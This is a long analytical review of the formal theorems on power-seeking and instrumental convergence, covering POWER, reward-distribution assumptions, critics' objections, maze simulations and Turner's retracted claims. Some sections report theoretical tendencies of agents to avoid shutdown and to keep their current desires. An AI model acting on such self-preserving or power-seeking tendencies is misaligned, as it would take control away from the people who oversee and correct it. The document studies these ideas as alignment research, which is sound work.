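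Optimality probability can also be proved continuous in the transition probabilities, which is weaker than Lipschitz continuity. The proof is short and isn't from any of these works. It requires that γ is fixed below 1, that rewards are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, and that no visit distribution is available through both actions. The best total after each action is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of rewards, and the weights change continuously with the transition probabilities. An action that is strictly better for some reward function therefore stays strictly better after a small enough change in those probabilities. Exact ties have probability zero under these assumptions, so they don't affect the result.

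This argument gives no bound on how small the irregularity has to be. It also fails at γ = 1, where Theorem 6.13 applies, because a tiny change in the dynamics can completely change the RSD. If a terminal state is given a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving to another terminal state, an agent there will eventually leave, and its long-run share of time in the original state drops from 1 to 0. Turner's sketch avoids this problem because it requires the visit distributions, not just the transition probabilities, to be nearly the same.

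The restriction to uniform rewards matters more. Return to the three exits with a 1% slip, but use the distribution with rare, extremely large losses. When *k* is large enough, even a 1% chance of the worse outcome dominates the expected value of an exit. Each exit is then only as good as the worse of its two terminal states, while the other action still offers the better of two. Measure each loss by its *U*. The smaller of the two ordinary losses has density 2(1 − *x*), and all three exits are worse than *x* with probability (1 − *x*²)³, so:

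$$P(\text{two ordinary terminal states are optimal})=\int_0^1 2(1-x)(1-x^2)^3\,dx=\frac{93}{140}\approx 0.664$$

Without slips, this probability would be 2/5. The result is the same with a slip probability of one in a million, provided *k* is large enough. So for any irregularity, however slight, some IID distribution reverses the ranking. The exact theorems hold for every orbit, but an approximate version can do so only if it also limits how extreme the rewards may be.

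No published proof of such a version seems to exist. Turner's thesis proves that optimality probability is continuous in the discount rate when rewards have a continuous distribution. It conjectures that optimality probability and POWER are both continuous in the transition dynamics. The later results by Turner and Tadepalli still require exact symmetries.

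## How the answer depends on the rewards and on the description of states

Counting options assumes that each one is equally likely to be the best. This is true for separate terminal states when rewards are IID, but real goals rarely produce IID rewards. A chess player who only wants to win values thousands of different checkmates equally, and someone who hates the sea will dislike every cabin on a ship. The numerical examples below don't come from a published source unless they are credited to someone.

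### Options that share a reward

Suppose one action leads to a junction with ten terminal states and another leads to a junction with two. If rewards are IID from a continuous distribution and γ is near 1, the first action is optimal with probability 10/12. Now suppose the ten states always share one reward, while the other two have independent rewards from the same distribution. There are then only three independent draws, two of them for states the second action leads to, so the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

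The sharing doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the ten states share a single draw with probability ρ and otherwise get ten independent draws, which makes ρ the correlation between any two of their rewards. Then:

$$P(\text{ten states are optimal})=\frac{\rho}{3}+(1-\rho)\,\frac{5}{6}=\frac{5}{6}-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

The count gives the right ranking until ρ reaches 2/3, but its probabilities are wrong well below that value. At ρ = 0.5, the count gives a probability of 0.83, while the actual probability is 0.58.

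Economists who study freedom of choice have a similar problem. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by the freedom they offer, without using anyone's preferences. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
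3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one by number of options. By the first axiom, {*a*} and {*b*} rank equally, so by the third, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} do too. Repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same size rank equally. The second and third axioms together imply that adding an option always raises a menu's rank.

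Critics object that near-identical options add little freedom. Under the axioms, a menu with only a train offers as much freedom as one with only a blue car, and adding a red car to both must keep them equal. But a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour.

Whether POWER ranks menus by their number of options depends on the reward distribution. For a far-sighted agent choosing among terminal states with uniform IID rewards, a menu of *n* options has POWER *n*/(*n* + 1), which satisfies all three axioms. But if the two cars nearly always have the same reward, their menu has POWER only slightly above 1/2, while the menu of the train and the red car has 2/3. The third axiom then fails, and POWER no longer depends only on the number of options.

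### Splitting one outcome into several

Describing the world in more detail can also change a count, even when the goals stay the same. In the original world with the locked Cellar, a far-sighted agent goes down with probability 1/3. Suppose a new description divides the Cellar into *k* states, one for each place on the floor where the agent could sit forever. The table gives the probability that going down is optimal, for uniformly distributed rewards and γ near 1.

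| Cellar states (*k*) | The goal ignores the spot | IID rewards, agent chooses the spot | IID rewards, chance chooses the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.258 |

If the agent chooses, going down is optimal with probability *k*/(*k* + 2), as for any *k* terminal states against two. If chance chooses, the expected reward for going down is the average of *k* draws. This average exceeds the reward of the better of the two rooms upstairs with probability 1/4 + 1/(12*k*), which is the expected square of the average.

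When the goal doesn't depend on the spot, all the Cellar states have the same reward, as the ten terminal states did. So whether the Cellar should count as one option or ten depends on whether the agent's rewards can differ between spots.

### Whether the modeller can choose the states

Ofer, a critic in the online discussion of the theorems, argued that the results depend on a subjective choice of model. Someone could say that one state in a diagram is really a million similar-looking states, and optimal policies would then tend to go there.

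Turner wrote that he used to believe this too but had come to think it was wrong. An agent's designers determine what it observes and which actions it can take. The real dynamics then determine which observation follows each action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the action, these facts fix the MDP. For an agent that sees the Pac-Man screen, the number of "game over" states is a matter of fact. Turner considered the suggestion that death by the red ghost is secretly five googolplex states (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros). He called it falsifiable and false, but accepted that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once.

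Another commenter replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the agent's interface. Pac-Man could be modeled with just three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then offer no more options than being caught. Turner answered that he wasn't claiming there was one correct interface, and that a prediction should combine the dynamics with beliefs about which agents people will build and which rewards those agents will have. The commenter thought that practical models have to balance simplicity against performance, and that reasonable ones would probably lead to similar conclusions about power-seeking. That is plausible for Pac-Man, but nobody in the discussion proved it.

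Ofer's main example was a sales chatbot. If the state is the whole text so far and the chatbot can always add any message, every history branches in the same number of ways.

In a small version of this case, an agent writes three letters, each A or B, and then stays in a terminal state that records the word. Each first letter leads to seven states: one text of one letter, two of two letters and four finished words. Swapping the first letter of every text maps the states that follow A onto those that follow B, and vice versa. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies in both directions, so in every orbit equally many reward functions favour each first letter. Under continuous IID rewards, each first letter is optimal with probability 1/2 at every γ. With *b* possible symbols, the probability is 1/*b*.

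Turner accepted that there is no general tendency here, because nothing that happens in the world can widen or narrow the agent's choice of text. Ofer pointed out that this depends on whether the state includes messages sent after the customer closes the browser window. If it doesn't, closing the window leads to a terminal state, and the branches are no longer equal.

Ofer and Turner disagreed more sharply about particular goals. Ofer argued that manipulating people and seizing control of computers might be optimal for a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments. Turner replied that this was a claim about one reward function, while instrumental convergence concerns most of them. Both points can be true, since a particular reward function can favour such behaviour even if there is no tendency towards it across all reward functions.

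Ofer then extended the argument to any environment with a fixed number of actions. If a device is added that records every action and affects nothing else, different sequences of actions lead to different states, as they did with the texts, so IID rewards favour no action. Ofer found it absurd that such a device could make instrumental convergence disappear.

The Hall shows what happens. Give the agent two buttons in every room, with no effect in the Cellar, and freeze everything after eleven presses. For γ near 1, IID rewards over three different sets of states give three different answers:

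| What the state records | Probability that going up is optimal |
|---|---|
| The room | 2/3 |
| The room and every button press, including those in the Cellar | 1/2 |
| The room and every button press until the Cellar door shuts | 1024/1025 |

In the second row, each first move leads to 1,024 possible final records. In the third row, going up still leads to 1,024, but going down leads to only one.

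Turner accepted the conclusion for most goals over the enlarged states. But he pointed out that the original goals can be translated into the new description, where they don't depend on the log and give the same optimality probabilities as before. He also objected that a log that keeps recording choices after the agent's death is unlike a security camera, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect what the camera films. The third row is closer to the camera case. Ofer replied that any deterministic environment whose past can be worked out from its present implicitly contains such a log, except where two actions have the same effect.

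Turner's answer settles the original complaint, because nobody can add states at will once an agent exists. But fixing the states doesn't make IID rewards over them realistic. For example, a camera in the corner of a room may record many details that the agent's builders would never reward.

### What a majority of permutations means

The theorems about "most" reward functions give equal weight to every member of an orbit, the set of variants of a reward function made by permuting the states. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some of these variants than others.

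The ten terminal states that share a reward are an example. Suppose the agent maximises average reward, and consider only permutations of the twelve terminal states. There are 66 ways to choose which two states have independent rewards while the other ten share one:

- In 45 cases, both independent states are among the ten on the larger side, which is then more likely to be optimal.
- In 20 cases, there is one on each side, and the two sides are equally likely to be optimal.
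- In one case, both are on the smaller side, which is then optimal with probability 2/3.

The side with more options is optimal under 45 of the reward functions and the smaller side under one. This count doesn't help predict what the agent will do if that one reward function describes the designers' goals.

Designers usually build rewards from features, such as a score or a distance, instead of choosing a number for each state. Suppose one action lets the agent reach any of nine terminal states, in which it has from one to nine coins, and a second lets it reach either of two, in which it has none or ten. There are 11!, or almost 40 million, ways to assign the rewards 0 to 10 to these states, one reward per state, and the first action is optimal for 9/11 of them. In only two of these reward functions does the reward always rise or always fall with the number of coins. The second action is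 optimal for both, because the highest reward goes to having either ten coins or none.

Turner said in the online discussion that he had been thinking about feature-based rewards but hadn't covered them. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues give the more general caveat that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the theorems' conditions if one has no prior information, but that there is prior information because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

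Ofer suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions. In a summary of the results, Shah replied that this simplicity prior wouldn't necessarily remove the effect. For any reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking, a slightly longer program can search for a suitable symmetry of the environment and apply it, producing a reward function that does. But he accepted that knowledge of what people want could matter more. If we know that someone loves books and cares little about food, it isn't very interesting that swapping the two would produce a reward function that favours the supermarket over the bookshop.

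Shah's argument limits how much a simplicity prior can change the result, but it doesn't preserve the majority. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a function's weight, and the added search takes *c* bits. Each function that doesn't favour power-seeking then has a partner with at least 2⁻ᶜ times its weight. If there are no ties, power-seeking is optimal with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{c}}$$

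This bound is 1/9 for three extra bits and about 1/1,000 for ten. Having *n* copies of the smaller set doesn't obviously help, because specifying one copy takes about log₂ *n* more bits, which cancels the gain from having *n* of them. The true probability could be much higher, but that doesn't follow from the symmetry alone.

### Random desires in philosophy

Philosophers have also asked what an agent with random goals would do, usually without MDPs. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

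In a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts that have different expected consequences. This agrees with option counting, since each act is one option, even if it is a lottery. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the numbers are IID and normally distributed, and no outcome could result from more than one act, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Acts that leave more to chance average over more outcomes, so they rarely have very high values, as with the loops and lotteries. With *n* acts, each still has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best.

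When there are several decisions in a row, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and Sia cares only about which one she gets, waiting on the first day is best with probability 4/5, the same probability as for driving past the first of the five parking places.

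A related bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can choose between two outcomes if she keeps her current desires, but would choose the first if her desires changed. Gallow shows that she is more likely than not to keep them, even if she might also care about whether her desires change. If the utilities are IID, the probability is 2/3, because she has two options if she keeps her desires and one if she doesn't.

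Gallow stresses that a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards survival. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to play. With at most two turns, she can refuse at once, play once or play twice, so a count gives playing a probability of 2/3. If her desires about the five possible outcomes are independent and normal, the probability that refusing is best can be calculated exactly:

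$$P(\text{refusing is best})=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(0.633)}{2\pi}\approx 0.36$$

Here 0.633 is the correlation between refusing's advantage over one of the other plans and its advantage over the other. Playing is therefore best with probability 0.64, slightly less than the count predicts, because both plans that involve playing have random outcomes.

The two biases can favor different choices. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a commenter's example. In the earlier case of three fair lotteries against two terminal states, the bias toward certainty was slightly stronger.

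Gallow's results also depend on how he describes outcomes. He argues that real decisions are "grand world" decisions, in which every outcome includes what Sia chose, because she might care about that too. This has much the same effect as Ofer's log. In the world with the unlocked Cellar, suppose the final outcome includes both the room where the agent ends up and whether it went through the Cellar. Going down then leads to three possible outcomes, and going up leads to two. If the rewards of these five outcomes are IID and nothing else matters, going down is optimal with probability 3/5, compared with 1/3 when only the rooms had rewards. Counting options again predicts which choice is more likely to be optimal, because going through the Cellar to the Garden is now a separate option from going there directly.

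Critics of the draft questioned the independence assumption, since an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Another objection was that comparing individual acts or plans misses the main issue, because any two plans may be equally likely to be preferred even if nearly all plans begin with the same step, such as improving technology. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes partly answers this, but only where more plans begin with one step than with another. Gallow said the probability distribution over desires was the assumption to challenge, and asked which distribution his critics would use instead.

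Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about the distribution. His agents face finite decision trees and care only about the final outcome. Their random utilities must satisfy three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change the probabilities.
- No region of possible utility functions has probability zero.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

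The first condition means that the distribution's orbit has only one member. It rules out distributions in which ten particular outcomes share a reward while two others don't. But it doesn't require the rewards to be independent, so a distribution can make it very likely that exactly one outcome is good, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be that one.

Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that an agent can still obtain after each choice. If one set includes the other and is larger, a random agent is more likely to make the choice that leads to it. Tarsney's agents get no rewards along the way, don't mind delay and break ties at random. With the unlocked Cellar, such an agent always goes down if the Cellar is best and does so half the time otherwise, so the probability of going down is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Going down leaves more rooms open, so the count predicts the more likely action,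 as it did under average reward in the school example. Under the earlier assumptions about the Cellar, that action was less likely to be optimal.

If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes permuted, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always strictly more likely. In Tarsney's example, one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and a lottery with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second action has more options, but both of its lotteries move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so it is better exactly when the agent prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which happens half the time. Tarsney shows that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set if the copy lies entirely in that set's interior, so that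 the agent can improve on each of the copy's lotteries in every direction.

He also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict these choices for every distribution that meets his conditions. With ten outcomes, his proof compares two positions with ten options each. In the first, the agent chooses one outcome to remove and gets each of the other nine with probability 1/9. In the second, it chooses one outcome to get with probability 1/4 and gets each of the others with probability 1/12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, with expected utility 1 against 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, with 1/4 against 1/9. Counting options ranks the positions as equal, but a randomly drawn agent can be almost certain to choose either one, depending on the distribution. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only for a given reward distribution.

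Tarsney expects power to predict an agent's behavior better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every option, so no other position can be better. He expects power to predict behavior less well in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable outcomes.

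Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney holds that a living agent can usually match what would happen after its death by doing nothing, so survival includes the option that death offers. If outcomes also record whether the agent is alive, as they can in Gallow's model, doing nothing and being dead are different outcomes, and an agent might prefer being dead.

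A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), questions the use of such results to predict behaviour. Like Thorstad, it distinguishes between finding power useful and pursuing it. It argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one, and that an agent would also have to accept the disempowerment of humanity as a consequence of gaining power. In a model with random rewards, the reward function already includes every drawback, so this becomes an objection to the distribution the rewards are drawn from. An agent that strongly objected to disempowering people would give a low reward to every outcome in which it had done so. Adding more such outcomes wouldn't make any of them more attractive, as with the ten states that share one reward.

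## Simulations and agents that are not optimal

The worlds so far are small enough to solve by hand, and their agents always act optimally. Computer experiments can handle larger worlds, but they are few and informal. Other work covers agents that don't know all their options or don't choose the best one.

### POWER in mazes

In *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*, Harris (2022) calculated POWER in gridworlds, which are floors or mazes divided into square cells. At each step the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Harris drew uniform IID rewards for the cells. For each draw, he found the optimal policy with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps updating its estimates of the states' values until they settle. The layouts were an open 3 × 3 grid, a maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells.

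In the maze at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and roughly the same at all cells of one kind. Counting the available moves predicts this pattern. For a very short-sighted agent, only the next cell's reward matters, so a cell with *n* choices, including staying, has POWER of about *n*/(*n* + 1). That gives 4/5 for a three-way junction, 3/4 for a corridor and 2/3 for a dead end.

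At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few central cells. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of moves. The bottom right of the maze is at least ten steps from one junction, while every cell is within seven steps of the other. The two have about the same POWER for a short-sighted agent, but the more central one has more for a far-sighted agent. The 220-cell grid showed the same change.

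A cell with fewer exits can even have more POWER. Take a maze shaped like the letter H, with three cells in each upright and one in the crossbar. (This example and the formula below are not from Harris's study.) If only one route joins any two cells and the agent can stay anywhere, then for γ near 1:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\approx\frac{N}{N+1}-(1-\gamma)\,\frac{D(s)-(N-1)}{2(N+1)}$$

Here *N* is the number of cells and *D*(*s*) is the total distance from *s* to all the others. The agent ends up in the best cell, whose reward averages *N*/(*N* + 1). Each cell it passes through on the way gives less reward, on average half as much as the best cell.

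| Cell in the H | Neighbouring cells | Total distance to the others | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar | 2 | 10 | 3/4 | 7/8 − 4(1 − γ)/16 |
| Junction | 3 | 11 | 4/5 | 7/8 − 5(1 − γ)/16 |
| Dead end | 1 | 16 | 2/3 | 7/8 − 10(1 − γ)/16 |

The differences in POWER are tiny when the agent is far-sighted. At γ = 0.99, the crossbar's POWER is only about 0.004 higher than a dead end's. Harris's animation of the maze rescales its colours at each discount rate, so a bright centre may have only a very small advantage. Harris also says that POWER always rises with γ. This is true if the agent can stay in every cell, but not in general. In the eight-state world, L1's POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises.

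Harris measured POWER, not how often optimal policies move to each cell. In mazes like the H, we can work out both. For γ near 1, the probability that a move is optimal is the share of cells that lie in that direction. Moving brings the agent one step closer to those cells and one step further from the rest, so moves with more cells ahead also lead to more POWER, and POWER ranks moves by how likely they are to be optimal. From a junction, moving to the crossbar is optimal with probability 4/7, and entering each dead end is optimal with probability 1/7.

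Ranking choices by the POWER they lead to overrates staying, though. The crossbar has the most POWER in the maze, but an agent there should stay only with probability 1/7. The number of exits tracks POWER best when γ is near 0, but then all the available choices are about equally likely to be optimal, however much POWER they lead to.

In a reply to a comment, Harris also proposed running an agent and plotting the POWER of each state it visits. He expected POWER to rise as the agent moved to a junction and fall as it went on to its goal. In mazes with only one route between cells, a far-sighted agent's POWER follows this pattern, although it may only rise or only fall on a given trip. Each step leaves more cells behind and fewer ahead, so once a step lowers POWER, all later steps do too. On the path between dead ends on opposite sides of the H, the total distances from each cell to all the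 others are 16, 11, 10, 11 and 16.

### Exits and value during learning

An algorithm that has not yet reached the optimal policy might overvalue states with many exits. The forum user D0TheMath tested this in a short post, *An idea about instrumental convergence for non-equilibrium RL algorithms*. In the post's model, resources such as wealth and energy correspond to states with many exits, and a few states have far more exits than the rest.

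The experiment used policy iteration, which alternates between calculating each state's value under the current policy and improving that policy. During this process, D0TheMath measured the correlation between a state's value and its number of exits. The correlation was often higher partway through than under the optimal policy.

This is weak evidence because the plot shows only five runs, D0TheMath calls it "a simple experiment I did this morning", and the details are in the code rather than the post. The correlation also uses values for particular reward functions, while POWER averages over many.

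The mazes suggest a possible explanation that isn't in the post. An algorithm that has looked only one step ahead will, on average, value the H's junctions most, because they have the most neighbours. Once it has looked far enough ahead, it will value the crossbar slightly more. An unfinished calculation can therefore resemble a short-sighted agent's reasoning, though the comparison with policy iteration is only approximate.

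D0TheMath also suggests that the effect might disappear if states with many exits are hard to reach, or if rewards are so common that the agent can find one without first finding such a state.

### Options the agent can't find

A learner may not know about some of its options. For example, in Turner and colleagues' world with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, two of the three terminal states on the right are almost impossible to find. They compare this to a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a buyer has the power to win with high probability.

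In their variant of POWER, a function called pol gives the agent's actual policy for each reward function:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right]$$

The average is over reward functions, the agent's action in *s* and the next state *s′*. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER. Turner and colleagues calculate it at the starting state for three levels of knowledge. The table gives those results for uniform IID rewards and γ = 1, and adds the values after going left and right.

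| What the agent knows | Start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent can therefore gain power by learning as well as by moving. What it learns can also change which move gives it more power.

With fewer actions, the agent might eventually find the hidden ones. If it has found each of them independently with probability *p*, its average POWER after going right is 1/2 + *p*/3 − *p*²/12. This exceeds the 2/3 on the left once *p* passes 2 − √2, or about 0.59. An agent that tries actions at random needs about 0.88 tries per available action to reach that probability, which is about 880 tries for 1,000 actions. With $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, it will never make enough tries in practice.

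### Decision rules that can be redirected

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and Turner later regretted the theory's focus on optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They treat a decision rule as a function of a parameter, such as a reward function, and ask whether changing the parameter can change the choice. In the simplest case, a rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes *A* to a set *B* if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. The earlier pairing argument then applies. If there are *n* such permutations and no two produce the same setting, the ratio of settings that favour *B* to settings that favour *A* is again at least *n* to 1.

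The parameter doesn't have to describe a goal. In one example, a decision rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die if the number is 1. Swapping the 1 for any other number makes Pac-Man survive.

The table compares several rules in the Pac-Man version of the candy example, where the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. For each rule, it shows how many of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes make survival more likely than death.

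| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose with probability proportional to e raised to the utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

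The last rule applies to the same three outcomes as the others, but changing the utilities can't affect its choice. So we need to know how many outcomes a change in the parameter can make the agent choose, not just how many are available.

The agent's behavior also depends on whether the parameter redirects immediate actions or later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent starts with five actions. Suppose that all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If the agent chooses according to rewards for the actions themselves, it will avoid the ladder for most reward functions, because there are four other actions. If it chooses according to later outcomes, it will usually take the ladder, because nearly all of those outcomes lie beyond it.

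Choosing an outcome at random also differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

Turner and Tadepalli trained no agents to test whether an agent leaves the game's first room. They argue that an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps will leave for most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. Real learning algorithms also have to find the screens outside. They say that DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room for any reward based on collected items, so changing such a reward can't make it leave. For DQN, the screens outside are like the hidden actions in the earlier example. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be far easier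 to redirect.

One step of their argument is less informative than it looks. They consider an agent that can explore three more rooms and end up with nothing, a key, a sword or both. They argue that if it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it leave. But they also assume that both items have positive rewards, so having both is always better than having only the key. An optimal agent would therefore leave without the swap.

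Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They also conjecture that an algorithm that approaches a rule with one of these tendencies will, under mild conditions, show the tendency after a finite time. Some condition is necessary because of ties. For example, the rule that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 treats survival and death equally in four of the six cases, so an algorithm still approaching that rule could favor either one.

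### Trained agents

Training rules out many reward functions, so a trained agent's goal isn't a random choice from all possible ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies the reward functions that remain. Its training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

They then put the agent in a new state from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One action there leads to shutdown. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states the agent can now reach, so permuting those rewards always gives another training-compatible goal.

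Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown optimal. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can reach and then keep revisiting. The agent would collect the shutdown state's reward only once, so avoiding shutdown is better after the swap if the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state is greater than 1. If *n* recurrent states meet this condition, the agent avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each orbit.

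The condition is easy to meet for a patient agent. If the agent needs *d* steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is

$$\frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

This is greater than 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that shutdown gives its reward only once. In the earlier examples, a terminal state gave its reward at every later step. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one neighbouring state where the agent can stay, and the two rewards are uniform and IID. At γ = 0.99, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/200 if its reward comes once, and 1/2 if it comes at every step. The agent has one alternative in both cases, so the number of options does not explain the difference. The assumption also explains why every state in a long loop can count towards *n*, whereas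 ten loops of 1,000 states each were usually worse than two terminal states in the earlier example.

Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge several other simplifying assumptions, including that rewards are never negative, that the agent learns a goal at all, and that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set. Their example, the video game CoinRun, casts doubt on the random draw. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere after training, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Going to the end is a simple goal that carries over from training, whereas a random draw would give the new states rewards unrelated to anything the agent had learned.

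A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured POWER or counted options in trained agents, though one may exist. The closest work measures how often language models show behaviour associated with instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1%, but this rate can't show whether the models chose actions that left more options open.

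*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows the language model OLMo-3 through its later training, using the same 76 tasks at each stage. The starting version was trained to imitate example answers. After training on preferences between answers, the model showed instrumental behaviour on a net 10 more tasks. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, it newly showed instrumental behaviour on 22 tasks, and the net increase was 16. By the end, it showed instrumental behaviour on 10 fewer tasks than the starting version.

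The tasks and their options were the same throughout, so the number of options can't explain why the behaviour first increased and then decreased. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare many possible goals and don't predict what happens during one course of training. But it does mean that counting the options in a task can't replace measuring the trained model.

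## The record of informal descriptions

People who knew the theorems well, including some who wrote them, have given false summaries of them. Most of these summaries left out the same few conditions.

### The claims that Turner withdrew

In late 2019 Turner published a forum post, describing seeking power in its title as "provably" instrumentally convergent in MDPs. The title now has "often" in place of "provably". He later said that he had claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power partly because he had misread one of his results.

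Turner (2019) made a similar claim in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of the 2021 paper. In the introduction to the January 2020 draft, he says he proves that "optimal action is likely proportional to the power it supplies the agent". This most naturally means that an action's chance of being optimal rises with the POWER of the state it leads to. But a figure later in the draft shows a case where the move to the state with less POWER is more likely to be optimal, and he concludes in the caption that agents don't always tend towards the states with the highest POWER.

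The theorem behind the sentence was about a different quantity. Turner divided the POWER of the starting state into contributions, one for each thing the agent could do from there. Apart from a scaling factor, an action's contribution for a far-sighted agent is

$$P(\text{action is optimal})\times\mathbb{E}\left[\text{average reward}\mid\text{action is optimal}\right]$$

The world with the unlocked Cellar, which isn't in the draft, shows the difference. Going down is optimal with probability 1/3 and going up with probability 2/3. In either case the agent ends up in the best of three rooms, worth 3/4 on average, so the two actions contribute 1/4 and 1/2 to the Hall's POWER of 3/4. These contributions are proportional to the probabilities. But the Cellar has a higher POWER (3/4) than the Library (2/3), even though going up to the Library is more likely to be optimal.

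The contributions can't help predict the optimal action, because calculating them requires the probability that the action is optimal. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological", since both sides depended on the same variable.

The proportionality is also only approximate when the options differ in kind. With three two-state loops against two terminal states, the contributions to POWER are 0.351 and 0.433, a ratio of 1.23 in favour of the terminal states, while the ratio of the probabilities of being optimal is 1.10. One reader restated the theorem more carefully for uniform rewards, saying that if one set of paths contributes 2*K* times as much POWER as another, it is at least *K* times as likely to be optimal. For a far-sighted agent choosing among terminal states, the factor of 2 arises because the average reward in the formula must lie between 1/2 and 1. Another reader asked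 what happens if one move contributes only 1.1 times as much, and Turner answered that it then depends on the environment.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah noticed the misreading. Turner amended the post and wrote *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which uses the trade-school example to rule out any theorem that agents seek the states with the most power. He still thought he had a good chance of proving a weaker claim in full generality, that from where it starts, an agent tends to seek states that give it more control over the future. About a year later he wrote that the weaker claim was also false. His new counterexample used a lopsided reward distribution and didn't depend on his definition of power.

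A list of sufficient conditions replaced these claims. The sixth version of the paper still assumed IID rewards. It covered far-sighted agents choosing between separate sets of final outcomes, and agents with any discount rate when one side's paths resemble part of the other's. By July 2021, Turner had dropped the IID assumption and was using orbits instead.

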